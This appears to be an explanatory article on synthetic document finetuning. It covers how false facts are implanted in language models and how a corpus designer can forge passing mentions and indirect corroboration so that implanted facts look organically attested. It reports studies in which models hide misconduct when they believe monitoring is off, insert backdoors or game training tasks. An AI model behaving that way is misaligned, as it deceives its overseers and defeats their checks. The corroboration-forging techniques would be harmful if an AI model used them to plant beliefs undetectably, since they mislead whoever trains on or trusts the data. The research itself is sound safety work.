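# Making implanted facts look organically attested: passing mentions, disagreement and later references in synthetic training documents

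## How facts are implanted with synthetic documents

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) is a method of changing what a large language model believes. A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, by learning to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. SDF continues this kind of training on documents written by another language model. These documents look like news stories, textbook passages or academic papers, and they all treat a chosen claim as true. After training on enough of them, the model usually behaves as though the claim were true, even if it is false and the original training data contradicted it. A claim that enters a model this way is an implanted fact. The person or team that decides what the documents say is the corpus designer.

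People write about true facts for their own reasons, so a model's training data includes direct reports of a fact, passing mentions of it, disagreements over its details and later works that assume it is true. For an implanted fact, the data includes these kinds of text only if a corpus designer adds them.

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025), a post from the AI company Anthropic that set out the method, uses "belief" loosely to mean behaving consistently with a fact in a wide range of contexts. The post leaves open whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense.

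### Why researchers implant facts

Most uses are in AI safety research. One is building "model organisms", models that researchers give a known flaw in order to study it. For *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for uncovering hidden behaviours, researchers had a model write a fictional account of scientists discovering a given behaviour in an AI system named PRISM-4. They used that account to generate 40,000 documents per behaviour. Because they know which behaviour they implanted, they can score an auditing method on whether it finds that behaviour.

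SDF can also draw out misconduct that a model hides when it suspects someone is watching. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) instructed the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 to care only about sales and to conceal this from its developers, then had it play a sales assistant whose customer asks about drawbacks. A memo in the prompt announced that monitoring was down. The model mostly treated the memo as a trap and withheld the drawbacks in only 11% of runs. After SDF on documents that made the memo credible, it withheld them in 90%. Across the main comparisons, which covered three models, the gap between watched and unwatched behaviour widened by 24 to 68 percentage points, though some versions of the monitoring cue barely changed it. Two of the three models got their hidden goals from a prompt, so the results are better evidence about the technique than about models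 that develop such goals naturally. The training also damaged the models' reasoning, and the researchers needed an extra training step to limit the harm.

Wang and colleagues had tried a cruder trap. They implanted the claim that human reviewers always skip code under an "ignore the below code" comment, and gave the model a prompt telling it to hide backdoors in its code. The model sometimes put the comment above its code, which would make the backdoors easy to find. It did this even though it recognised the claim as false when asked to weigh it against the truth. Stating the claim in the prompt also worked, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer SDF.

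The same team also used false facts to override dangerous ones. They taught a model wrong information about making ricin, methamphetamine and Molotov cocktails, and about breaking into a high-security laboratory. When they used a long adversarial prompt to get past its refusals, the model almost always gave the false information, such as a Molotov cocktail recipe containing orange juice and baking soda.

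Documents can also shape what a model believes about AI systems, including itself. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, found that documents that only discuss whether Anthropic's model Claude games its training tasks can make a model do so more or less. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Models given different documents end up with different values, even when the later training is identical. The approach can fail, as in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), where documents described a world in which people had come to see gaming training tasks as helpful to alignment, but did not stop the gaming from spreading into wider misbehaviour.

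Wang and colleagues advise caution about using SDF outside research. When asked, current models often express discomfort at the idea of learning falsehoods, and a model that expects people to edit its beliefs has less reason to trust what people tell it. Wang and colleagues recommend that anyone who applies SDF to a widely deployed model tell the model that they have done so, even if they don't disclose the particular facts.

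### From one description to forty thousand documents

An invented fact called "Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring" illustrates how the pipeline works. It appears in the appendix of *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), the fullest study of how deeply models believe implanted facts. Some market traders watch for price levels derived from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. According to the invented fact, traders drift towards those levels without knowing it, because the human brain prefers proportions based on the golden ratio. A Dr. Elena Marconi supposedly discovered the effect in 2018.

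The process starts with a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world where the fact is true. The one for Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring, a fictional effect, is six paragraphs long and describes invented research and trading results that support it. In this world, an Oxford institute has analysed 14 million retail trades and found orders clustering at the predicted levels, and a Stanford neuroscientist, Dr. James Chen, has seen the mechanism in brain scans. High-frequency trading firms have built the effect into their algorithms, and a Swiss hedge fund, Aurelius Capital, reports that doing so made its predictions 23% more accurate.

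Besides making the fact more persuasive, the elaboration is also meant to keep thousands of documents consistent with one another. A bare statement of a changed fact leaves its consequences open. For example, Slocum and colleagues ask whether the year on Earth would have a different length if gravity weakened with the cube of distance, or whether something would preserve it. The universe context settles such questions once for all the documents.

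A language model extracts a list of key facts from the universe context. These are short statements that together make up the claim. In the running example, one might be that orders cluster at 23.6%, 38.2% and 61.8% of a recent price move. For each key fact, the model brainstorms document types, which are kinds of text where the fact could naturally appear, and expands each type into several document ideas. For example, if the type is a trade magazine, one idea might be a profile of how Aurelius Capital rebuilt its forecasts. The model then writes several full documents for each idea. Most of this method comes from two earlier studies of misaligned models. Wang and colleagues added a last step, in which a model criticises each draft and rewrites it for realism and consistency.

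They first reported that this revision greatly strengthened belief. In June 2025 they corrected that result because a bug had kept the universe context from the model that wrote the first drafts. The drafts sometimes contradicted that context, and revision had been fixing the contradictions. Without the bug, revision still helps, but less. Slocum and colleagues found that one round improves belief and that a second adds nothing or slightly hurts.

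To test whether varying document types and ideas matters, Slocum and colleagues had a model paraphrase the universe context 40,000 times and compared the result with corpora of the same size built from growing numbers of distinct writing prompts. Variety made little difference on direct questions about the fact but a large difference on tasks where the fact mattered only indirectly. This suggests that varied documents connect the fact to more of what the model already knows.

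The method has changed little since. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) starts from five to eight paragraphs of universe context, six to ten key facts and eighteen document types, which are combined with different registers and lengths. A final editing pass removes placeholders, hedging and any allusion to the true version of the fact.

### The training mix

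Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on 40,000 synthetic documents per fact in their main experiments. The documents average about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), for a total of about 20 million tokens per fact. Generating them cost about $80 per fact with the model the team mostly used, and would have cost $16 with a cheaper one.

A model trained on these documents alone learns the fact but, as a side effect, also learns that text tends to be about that fact. For example, after the team implanted a fact about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, the model could bring up the drug when a user asked for advice on choosing a career in healthcare policy.

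Two measures reduce this. The team mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages unrelated to the fact, equal to the number of synthetic documents. They also put the same short tag at the start of every synthetic document and masked it, so the model was never trained to predict the tag itself. The model learns to produce text about the fact when the tag comes first and ordinary text when it does not, but it still learns the content of the documents. With both measures, models could hardly ever name their implanted fact when asked what they had recently learned, though they still mentioned its subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

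In runs with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. At 10,000, answers to direct questions already showed firm belief in the more plausible facts, while belief in the least plausible kept rising with more documents. Repeating a small set of documents also works for plausible facts, but less well for implausible ones. Belief in the claim about "ignore" comments fell from 80% to 50% when the team replaced 40,000 distinct documents with 2,000 repeated ones. *Shallow Beliefs* used a larger corpus of about 56,000 documents and 200 million tokens, or some 3,500 tokens per document.

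Each new set of facts also requires a new training run. Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid this by training one model on documents about thousands of facts. A tag before each document stated its fact, so that the model would learn to believe whatever the tag contained. On some tests this worked nearly as well as ordinary SDF, but the model gave up its beliefs more readily when a user pushed back.

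### Four kinds of fact

How well this works depends heavily on the fact being implanted. Slocum and colleagues sort their facts into four categories, based partly on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its original training data contains little or nothing.

| Category | What the fact conflicts with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After knowledge cutoff | Nothing in the training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
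| Before knowledge cutoff | Reports of a recent event, though no basic knowledge | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 |
| Subtle | Technical knowledge, on inspection | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | Elementary science or history | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring is one of the subtle facts. It sounds like something a behavioural economist might find, and only a reader who knows the field would notice that Dr. Marconi is absent from the literature.

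These categories are rough. A finer measure is the probability that a model, before any training, puts on the false answers to multiple-choice questions. This probability predicted the success of SDF fairly well across the 24 facts in the study, accounting for about 60% of the variation on most tests. The model's own rating of a fact's plausibility, on a scale of one to ten, predicted much less.

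### Belief depth

A model can repeat a claim without really believing it, so Slocum and colleagues measure belief depth, which is how much an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from pretraining. They divide it into generality, robustness and internal representation.

Generality means that the model uses the fact in tasks only indirectly related to it. One test is a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation of a quantity several steps removed from the fact. For the running example, the researchers asked for the total tuition revenue of graduate programmes combining psychology and quantitative finance in the northeastern United States, without mentioning Fibonacci. The finetuned model cited Dr. Chen's brain scans and the success of Aurelius Capital as reasons why these programmes were in demand, then calculated its estimate.

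An implanted belief is robust if the model keeps it when challenged. In the most direct test, a second model argues against the fact for four turns, pointing out the contradictions the fact creates. Models with SDF beliefs often argued back, citing details from the universe context. Longer reasoning before an answer also had almost no effect on the beliefs.

The researchers test the model's internal representation of a fact with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. They train the probe to separate true from false statements of general knowledge, then apply it to the implanted fact and to the true fact it replaced. The implant passes this test if the probe labels the false statement true and the true one false.

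SDF did better on these measures than two alternatives, prompting and mechanistic editing. Models given the fact only in their prompt used it widely, and their activations passed the ordinary probe, but they often abandoned the fact under pressure. Mechanistic editing, which alters the weights that store an association, rarely produced a belief that models applied beyond the edited sentence. For most facts outside the egregious category, SDF produced beliefs that models applied to related tasks and kept under pressure.

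Egregious facts stayed brittle. For example, a model trained on the inverse cube law applied it when solving physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it. In a stricter probing test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to tell them apart, testing each probe on a topic absent from its training data. The probes missed every false event from after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five from before it, but caught all the other false facts. A probe can respond to quirks of the training text, so detection does not necessarily mean that the model disbelieves a fact. Still, the result leaves subtle facts such as Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring in an intermediate position, since models generally use and defend them but the activations still differ from those for true facts.

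## The traces a true fact leaves in text, and what an implanted fact lacks

If traders really drifted towards Fibonacci levels without knowing it, signs of the discovery would turn up in many texts about other subjects. Dr. Marconi would appear on a university's staff page and in the acknowledgements of colleagues' papers. Traders would complain on forums that the effect had stopped making them money. A profile of Swiss hedge funds would mention Aurelius Capital in half a sentence.

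Organic text is text that people write for their own purposes, with no interest in implanting the fact. A fact's organic footprint is all the traces it leaves in such text. An invented fact has no organic footprint, apart from chance resemblances such as a real scientist named James Chen.

The corroboration gap is the difference between the traces a fact would leave in text if it were true and the traces it has in all of the model's training data, including the synthetic documents. A corpus designer can therefore narrow the gap by imitating the missing traces. More documents of the usual kind don't help much, because the standard pipeline builds every document around one of the key facts. A minor effect in behavioural finance would probably not be the main subject of 40,000 documents, so Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring ends up with too many direct reports and too few mentions in texts about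 something else.

Nobody can observe the traces a false claim would have left in text if it were true, so the best guide is how people write about real things. Researchers have measured several aspects of this.

### Passing mentions

Most of the people, places, organisations and other things a text mentions are not central to it. Computational linguists call these things entities, and call the central ones salient. In *A New Entity Salience Task with Millions of Training Examples*, Dunietz and Gillick (2014) studied 110,639 New York Times articles with summaries by the newspaper's library scientists, and counted an entity as salient if the summary also named it. About 14% of the 2.2 million entities were salient, or about three of the roughly 20 in an average article.

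The exact share depends on how salience is defined. Two linguists who rated 50 of the articles without seeing the summaries agreed only moderately with each other, and less well with the labels derived from the summaries. *Scalable Detection of Salient Entities in News Articles* (Asgarieh, Thadani and O'Hare, 2024) gives figures for three news collections, including a New York Times set that averages 2.6 salient and 17.4 non-salient entities per article. In a small Wikinews collection, where crowd workers judged importance directly, the averages are 9.7 and 18.2. Non-salient entities therefore make up 87% of the total in the New York Times set and 65% in the Wikinews collection.

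The pattern extends beyond news. In *What makes an entity salient in discourse?*, Zeldes and Lin (2025) analysed English texts ranging from courtroom transcripts to Reddit threads, with five summaries of each. More than 62% of mentions were of entities that appeared in none of the summaries, and over 72% of entities were mentioned only once in their text. For example, a travel guide to Oakland names Amy Tan and Maya Angelou as writers the city nurtured, but none of its summaries includes either.

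These studies count the entities in a text, whereas a footprint consists of all the texts that mention one fact, though the two counts are related. About 86% of all pairings of a New York Times article with an entity in it are passing mentions, but famous entities dominate that average. Congress comes up in passing in many articles, while a small hedge fund may appear mostly in articles about itself. A scientific finding is also not quite an entity. So the measurements are good evidence that widely known things get mostly passing mentions, but they don't give the right proportion for Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring.

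### Attention over time

Interest in an event or a work tends to fade quickly at first and slowly afterwards. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) describes an earlier model of this on a scale of years, in which attention after t years is C₁e^(−αt) + C₂e^(−βt), the sum of a part that shrinks fast and a part that shrinks slowly. The model fits citations of papers and patents, and online attention to songs, films and biographies. The fast part corresponds to memory that people maintain by talking to one another, and the slow part to memory that texts and institutions preserve. Conversation dominates for about 5.6 years with music and 20 to 30 years with biographies.

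Citations and page views are only stand-ins for mentions in text, and the curve describes only the decline after a peak. It is also too coarse for news, where interest can rise and collapse within days, so the 2022 paper proposes a separate daily model. A corpus designer can still aim for the general shape. For example, a discovery from 2018 should have a burst of coverage around that date, followed by increasingly infrequent citations, textbook paragraphs and passing references.

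### Differences between accounts

People who write about the same thing also choose different details. Zeldes and Lin used five summaries of each text, which give a rough measure of this. Nearly 17% of mentions were of entities that all five summaries included, and 62% were of entities that none included. The summaries differed on the remaining fifth or so.

The summaries differ only in what they leave out, and a language model wrote many of them. Still, these differences arose among summaries of a single text. Reporters who had spoken to different people about Dr. Marconi's work would presumably differ more. One might report 14 million trades, another might write "millions", and a third might credit the analysis to the wrong Oxford institute. Documents from one universe context have little reason to diverge in this way.

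### What gives Wikipedia hoaxes away

People planted invented facts in large bodies of text long before SDF. A Wikipedia hoax is an article about something that does not exist, such as Balboa Creole French, supposedly the language of an island in California. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) studied 21,218 articles that English Wikipedia editors had flagged as hoaxes and then deleted. Trusted volunteers check each new article, and editors flagged 90% of these hoaxes within an hour of that check. About 1% survived for more than a year.

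The researchers picked 301 successful hoaxes, which had lasted at least a month and drawn at least five views a day. For each one they sampled a real article from the same day, along with a hoax that had failed and a real article that editors had wrongly flagged. They then searched Wikipedia's entire revision history for other articles that had used each title before its article existed.

| | Successful hoaxes | Real articles |
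|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 134 | 71 |
| Median number of links to other articles | 11 | 12 |
| Title appeared in another article beforehand | 40% | 60% |
| First appearance was over a year beforehand | 35% | 75% |
| First appearance was under an hour beforehand | 24% | under 5% |
| An anonymous user added the first appearance | 45% | 19% |

(The last three rows cover only titles that had appeared beforehand.)

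The hoaxes look respectable on the page, since they are longer than real articles and have about as many links. They differ more in how other Wikipedia articles mention their subjects. A real subject has usually come up in other articles long before it gets its own. Many hoax subjects had earlier mentions too, but often an anonymous user had added them shortly before the hoax appeared. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the hoaxers planted these mentions themselves. Some of the older mentions are probably coincidences, since the search only looked for matching words. For example, it would count a Bob Dylan song title containing "The Times" as a mention of the newspaper.

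Hoaxes also differed from real articles in a less obvious way: the pages they linked to were less likely to link to one another. A real article's links tend to lead to pages on the same subject, which often link to each other. A hoaxer can easily add a dozen links, but finding a dozen related pages that fit an imaginary subject is harder. Server logs also showed that readers reached the average hoax through only 1.1 different incoming links. The researchers made no such count for real articles, so the study does not establish that hoaxes have fewer incoming links.

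The team trained a classifier on all these features, plus the editing history of each article's creator. It was right 92% of the time on an equal mix of successful hoaxes and real articles. When they ran it on the rest of Wikipedia, it flagged the article on Steve Moertel, a supposed popcorn entrepreneur, which had survived almost seven years.

People did much worse than the classifier in a separate experiment. Raters saw 320 pairs, each with one hoax and one real article, and had to pick out the hoax without searching the web. The researchers had chosen real articles that, as a group, resembled the hoaxes in length, links and formatting. Across 3,200 judgements, the raters were right 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The classifier scored 86% on the same pairs, but only 47% when limited to features visible on the page. The raters tended to suspect short articles, although the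 hoaxes were usually the longer ones. *Hoaxpedia* (2024), a later collection of 311 hoax articles, likewise attributes the difficulty of detection to hoaxers who follow Wikipedia's style guidelines.

The lesson for implanted facts is that a fabrication can be convincing in its own text and still be exposed by its surroundings. The study does not isolate the effect of earlier mentions. The creator's editing history was one of the classifier's most useful features, but ordinary training documents rarely come with anything like it. The links among neighbouring pages were about equally useful, and they have a counterpart in ordinary text, where related subjects come up together. The data covers only hoaxes that someone eventually caught, so the best ones may be missing.

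### When silence is evidence

A historian who doubts an event because no source mentions it is making an argument from silence. Such arguments have a poor reputation because writers leave out most of what happens and many documents are lost. *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (Duncan, 2012) lists three strict conditions, gathered by John Lange in 1966, for a conclusive argument from silence: a surviving document does not mention the event, its author meant to list every event of that kind, and the author could not have overlooked this one. A complete register of Swiss funds that omitted Aurelius Capital would meet these conditions, but a newspaper's business pages that omitted it would not.

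Few silences are so clear-cut, and Lange thought historians needed a version of the argument based on probability. Timothy McGrew offered one in 2014, which Milstead (2018), in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, explains and extends. McGrew asks how likely the author would have been to notice the event, how likely the author would then have been to record it, and how likely the record would have been to survive and reach us. Multiplying the three gives a rough chance of finding a mention if the event happened. If each is 0.9, the chance is about 73%, and silence raises the probability that the event never happened from 50% to 79%. If each is 0.67, silence raises it to less than 60%. Milstead considers a case where historians know one author only through another, which doubles the number of steps to six. With a probability of 0.6 at each step, silence is almost no evidence that the event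 never happened.

Archaeologists are much more willing to argue from silence, and Wallach (2019) defends them in *Inference from absence*. People who live somewhere for a generation leave behind many durable objects, and a careful excavation will probably find some. Suppose the dig has an 80% chance of detecting a trace, and there is a 10% chance that a stray object from the period is there even if nobody lived on the site. Finding nothing is then nearly five times as likely if the site was uninhabited as if it was inhabited. For a rare fossil, with a 10% chance of detection, the ratio is only 1.1. The argument works when a searcher can fairly claim that good evidence would have turned up by now if the hypothesis were true. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls this condition epistemic coverage.

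### How much silence should count

A model's training data contains a vast number of texts that each have a small chance of mentioning a given fact. Suppose people have written 10,000 texts in which the fact could naturally have come up, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of leaving a trace, meaning that it mentions the fact and reaches the training data. The average number of traces, λ, is then 10,000/2,000, or 5. The chance that one particular text leaves no trace is 1 − 1/2,000, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − 1/2,000)^10,000, which is very close to e^(−λ).

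Now imagine a reader who has seen persuasive direct reports of the fact and puts the odds at 9 to 1 that it is true, a probability of 90%. The reader searches all the organic text and finds no trace. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of silence if the fact is true ÷ chance of silence if it is implanted)

If an implanted fact is certain to leave no traces, the change in the odds depends only on e^(−λ), the chance that a true fact leaves none. With λ = 5, that chance is about 0.7%, and the odds that the fact is true fall from 9 to 1 to about 0.06 to 1, a probability of roughly 6%. With λ = 0.2, the chance is about 82%, and the odds fall only to 7.4 to 1, or 88%, so the reader has learned very little.

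Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring resembles the case where λ is 5, or an even stronger case. Research and trading on the scale that its universe context describes would leave many traces, so 5 would be a cautious estimate for a model whose data extends several years past the supposed discovery in 2018. Rich universe contexts therefore have a hidden drawback, because the details that make a fact persuasive also increase the number of traces it should have left. If the claim were only that one researcher had seen a faint pattern in a small sample, the corroboration gap would be much smaller.

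If a corpus designer instead implants an obscure claim, such as that a village library replaced its roof in 1987, λ could easily be 0.2 or less, so the absence of any other mention should not raise suspicion.

The same goes for very recent facts. Training data that ends in 2024 cannot contain organic reports of Indonesia withdrawing its BRICS application in January 2025, whether or not it happened, so λ is 0 and the odds stay at 9 to 1. This may partly explain why probes failed to pick out implanted facts from after the knowledge cutoff. Another explanation is that the model tended to find these facts plausible before any training on them. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and implanted versions in which they had not occurred.

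Many other implanted facts contradict news reports or textbooks that the model has already seen, which is a worse problem than having no mentions elsewhere. The true version has left its own traces in the training data, and adding imitation traces for the false version does not remove them. A lack of mentions matters most for pure inventions like Dr. Marconi's effect, which have no competing account.

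### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the reader knows λ, but in practice the reader has to guess, and that uncertainty weakens the argument. Suppose λ is equally likely to be 5 or 0.2. The chance of silence is then the average of 0.7% and 82%, or about 41%, which leaves the odds at 3.7 to 1. Using the average λ of 2.6 instead would give odds of about 0.7 to 1 and make the silence seem like much stronger evidence against the fact than it is. A reader who thinks the fact might have been obscure should therefore stay fairly open to it.

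It also assumes that traces appear independently. Real ones often come in clusters, because one press release or news agency report leads to many articles. If traces come in batches of five, five expected traces amount to an average of one batch, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−1), or 37%. The odds then fall only to 3.3 to 1. Clustering also affects positive evidence, since many documents with a common source are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones.

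Complete coverage is the least realistic assumption for a language model. Developers filter and deduplicate training data, and much specialist writing is behind paywalls. The model also cannot search its training data. It can use only what training stored in its weights, and a single passing mention may leave nothing it can recall. If it would retain one trace in ten, λ drops from 5 to 0.5, the chance of finding none is 61%, and the odds are still 5.5 to 1. Access to web search would restore much of the lost coverage. Even with good coverage, the calculation describes what a careful reader could conclude, and a model trained to predict the next word need not reason this way.

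An implanted fact may still have apparent traces, either by coincidence or because someone planted them. Archaeologists have the same problem with stray objects, and Wallach describes how they often treat one or two finds as if they were none. A small change to the calculation shows when that is reasonable. Suppose a true fact would leave 5 traces on average and a false one 0.1, and the reader finds exactly one. The chance of exactly one trace is λe^(−λ), which is 3.4% for the true fact and 9% for the false one. The odds in favor of the fact fall from 9 to 1 to about 3.4 to 1, so a lone mention still counts slightly against it, though far less than finding none would. Two mentions would raise the odds to nearly 170 to 1. That jump depends on the reader believing that false facts rarely acquire traces, which is much harder to justify if the reader knows that corpus designers plant them.

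## Mentioning the fact in passing

A text can state a fact, elaborate on it with supporting detail, assume it as background, or mention it in passing. Here is an invented sentence of each kind about Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring.

| Stance | Example |
|---|---|
| State | Retail traders unconsciously place their orders near price levels derived from the Fibonacci sequence. |
| Elaborate | Orders in the Oxford sample of 14 million trades clustered at 23.6%, 38.2% and 61.8% of the last price move, as Dr. Marconi had predicted. |
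| Assume | Since retail orders will have piled up at the 61.8% level, split any large sale before the price gets there. |
| Mention in passing | The flat's last tenant, a postdoc in Elena Marconi's anchoring lab, left us a very good coffee machine. |

A sentence that assumes a fact looks like one that mentions it in passing, because neither argues for the fact. You can tell them apart by deleting the fact. Without the anchoring effect, the advice about splitting a sale has no reason behind it, while the coffee machine story loses only a detail about the tenant.

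A stance describes how a sentence treats the fact, but the corroboration gap depends more on what the whole document is about. A profile of Dr. Marconi that mentions the brain scans in passing is still another direct report of her work.

### Testimony that nobody meant to give

The French medievalist Marc Bloch, in *Apologie pour l'Histoire ou Métier d'Historien*, which he was writing in 1942, divides historical evidence into the intended and the unintended. Herodotus wrote his history so that people would remember what the Greeks and their enemies had done. The Egyptians who placed guides to the afterlife in tombs expected only the dead and the gods to use them. A monastery kept the papal bull granting its exemption so that the monks could show it to an interfering bishop.

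Bloch observes that historians increasingly rely on unintended evidence, which he calls "witnesses in spite of themselves". Earlier scholars took most of their Roman history from writers such as Livy and Suetonius, but in Bloch's day much of the Roman history in textbooks came from inscriptions, papyri and coins.

Writers sometimes give evidence unintentionally because they think a point is too obvious to explain. *Marwick on Witting and Unwitting Testimony* quotes the historian Arthur Marwick, who describes unwitting testimony as evidence that writers do not realise they are giving, because their contemporaries would already know it or take it for granted. A trading manual that gave advice about the 61.8% level without saying why the level mattered would be an example.

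In *Horae Paulinae* (1790), the English clergyman William Paley used a similar idea to test for forgery. He compared the letters that bear Saint Paul's name with the Acts of the Apostles, which tells Paul's story. Agreement between them would prove little if someone had compiled Acts from the letters, forged the letters from Acts, or drawn both from a common source. In each case, someone would have arranged the agreement on purpose. Paley therefore looked for agreements that nobody seemed to have arranged, and called this quality "undesignedness".

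For example, Acts says that Timothy's mother was Jewish, and a letter to Timothy reminds him that he has known the scriptures since childhood. The two remarks fit together, although neither repeats the other. By contrast, Paley doesn't use the account of the Last Supper in the first letter to the Corinthians, because it matches Luke's gospel almost word for word and a forger could have copied it.

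Some of Paley's coincidences take several steps to find. In the letter to the Romans, Paul is about to take money from Macedonia and Achaia, two regions of Greece, to poor Christians in Jerusalem. Acts describes the journey without mentioning the money, but four chapters later Paul defends himself before a governor and says in half a sentence that he had come to bring alms. The first letter to the Corinthians mentions a collection in Corinth, the capital of Achaia, and the second mentions one in Macedonia. Paley argues that the more steps a reader needs, the less likely it is that someone contrived the agreement. *Undesigned Coincidences*, a chapter in one of his later books, lists the signs of an honest agreement, among them that it is hidden, minute and oblique.

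### What a forger can plant

A forger can plant evidence of this kind too. Bloch admits that forged papal bulls are plentiful and that business letters sometimes contain lies, but he argues that the people who distorted such documents did not do it to mislead later historians. That argument does not apply to synthetic documents, because a corpus designer produces all of them for the model that will train on them.

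Paley replied that an impostor who adds names and circumstances risks contradicting other accounts, so he expected forgers either to leave out particulars or to choose ones that nobody could check. He examined two letters forged in Paul's name and found one of each sort. The letter to the Laodiceans strings together sentences from the accepted letters and avoids circumstances. A letter to the Corinthians, preserved in Armenian, opens with a list of correspondents nobody had heard of, and its story does not fit into Acts.

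The universe context for Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring has the same weakness as the Armenian letter. Elena Marconi and Aurelius Capital appear nowhere outside that context, so ordinary text neither contradicts nor supports them.

Language models have made indirect evidence much easier to forge. Suppose one document is a notice telling tenants of a Swiss office building that Aurelius Capital will take over the second floor in March 2021, and another is an interview with a data engineer who joined the fund that spring and complains that there were not enough desks. Neither mentions anchoring, but together they suggest that the fund was growing quickly after it rebuilt its forecasts. A human forger would seldom bother with such a pair, because most readers would miss the connection, but a corpus designer can generate thousands of pairs and needs only some of them to have an effect.

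This takes planning that the standard pipeline lacks. A person or model has to invent the office move, decide which half goes in which document, and keep both halves out of the list of key facts. Even then, the result only imitates unintended testimony, and it loses most of its value for a reader who suspects somebody planted it.

### A pipeline that asks for passing mentions

Sutradhar and Roger's pipeline is the clearest recorded use of the four stances. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5 writes the documents from instructions that combine the eighteen document types, six registers (encyclopedic, journalistic, casual, technical, enthusiast and instructional), three target lengths (110, 280 and 520 words) and the four stances.

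That makes 18 × 6 × 3 × 4 = 1,296 combinations. One might be a casual 110-word forum post that mentions the fact in passing, and another a 520-word technical manual that assumes it. The team aimed for 500 documents per fact when training one model on many facts, so most combinations never occur for a given fact. If the stances come up equally often, each fact gets about 125 documents that should mention it only in passing.

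After the editing pass, a mechanical check drops documents that are shorter than 40 characters or contain text, such as "metadata", that would show they were synthetic.

Other parts of the process work against passing mentions. The team filters documents partly by how well they keep to the topic, but a good passing mention sits in a document about something else. If the topic is set to anchoring, the filter will reject the story of the coffee machine. The editing pass also removes hedging, but people often hedge when they mention a half-remembered finding, as in "that Fibonacci thing, if I've got the name right".

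The fact also tends to become the main subject of any text it appears in. Sutradhar and Roger print a training document claiming that the Juno spacecraft found Jupiter's Great Red Spot gone in December 2026. The document is titled "Goodbye to the Great Red Spot" and mourns the storm from the first line. Towards the end, the writer remarks that textbooks have switched to the past tense. That remark would have been an excellent passing mention in an essay about how hard it is to revise textbooks.

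One way to avoid this would be for a model to first write a document about an unrelated subject, without seeing the universe context, and then add one detail where it fits. The filter could check that the detail is there and that the document still makes sense without it.

Sutradhar and Roger trained on all the stances together. Their main experiments compare training methods and numbers of facts, so they don't show how much the passing mentions contributed.

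### Variety and belief

Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents help with indirect reasoning but not with direct questions. This is only indirect evidence for passing mentions, because their documents varied in type and underlying idea, and the pipeline still built every one to reinforce the fact. Passing mentions would add another kind of variety, which may or may not help in the same way.

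In another comparison, the team replaced the documents with plain exposition, which explained the fact without the format of a news story or textbook. These passages were shorter, so the team generated more of them to match the number of tokens. The full documents still worked better, perhaps because their occasion, audience and other topics give the model more to connect the fact to. But the same study found that clear, direct reinforcement strengthened belief much more than realism did, and passing mentions are among the least direct forms of reinforcement.

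Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, found a similar advantage for documents. They invented 100 events, had a model write a structured fact sheet for each, and expanded the sheets into news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. They trained models on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. Training on the fact sheets improved multiple-choice answers the least, even though the model had memorised most of the sheets.

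The comparison is confounded because there were far fewer sheets than documents, so the model saw each sheet many more times. That repetition alone could explain the poor result. Scores also rose on questions about events the researchers had left out of training, so the models may have partly learned what these invented stories tend to be like.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares training on a single repeated statement with training on restatements, questions and answers, and implications. The study scored each answer both leniently and strictly. The lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the strict ones after repetition, but only 3 to 4 points higher after varied training. These gaps appeared on questions that required the model to apply the fact, combine it with others or reason about a counterfactual. Varied recall and paraphrase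 prompts helped even when the training contained no worked applications.

### Stated and implied facts

None of these experiments separates stated facts from implied ones. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) come closest in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*. They invented countries, their capital cities and the animals those cities are famous for. For example, the capital of Andoria is Copperton, which is famous for its lions.

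One corpus stated each fact in ten different wordings. The other only implied it through a small puzzle. To imply that Paris is the capital of France, for example, a text would assign red to London, green to Paris and blue to Rome, then say that the capital of France is green. The team also tried both methods on real facts recently added to Wikipedia. The results for Llama 3 8B follow.

| Test | Trained on stated facts | Trained on implied facts |
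|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, simple questions | 100% | 100% |
| Invented facts, multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Invented facts, combining two facts | 38.8% | 92.5% |
| Real facts, simple questions | 98.5% | 97.8% |
| Real facts, combining several facts | 61.3% | 74.6% |

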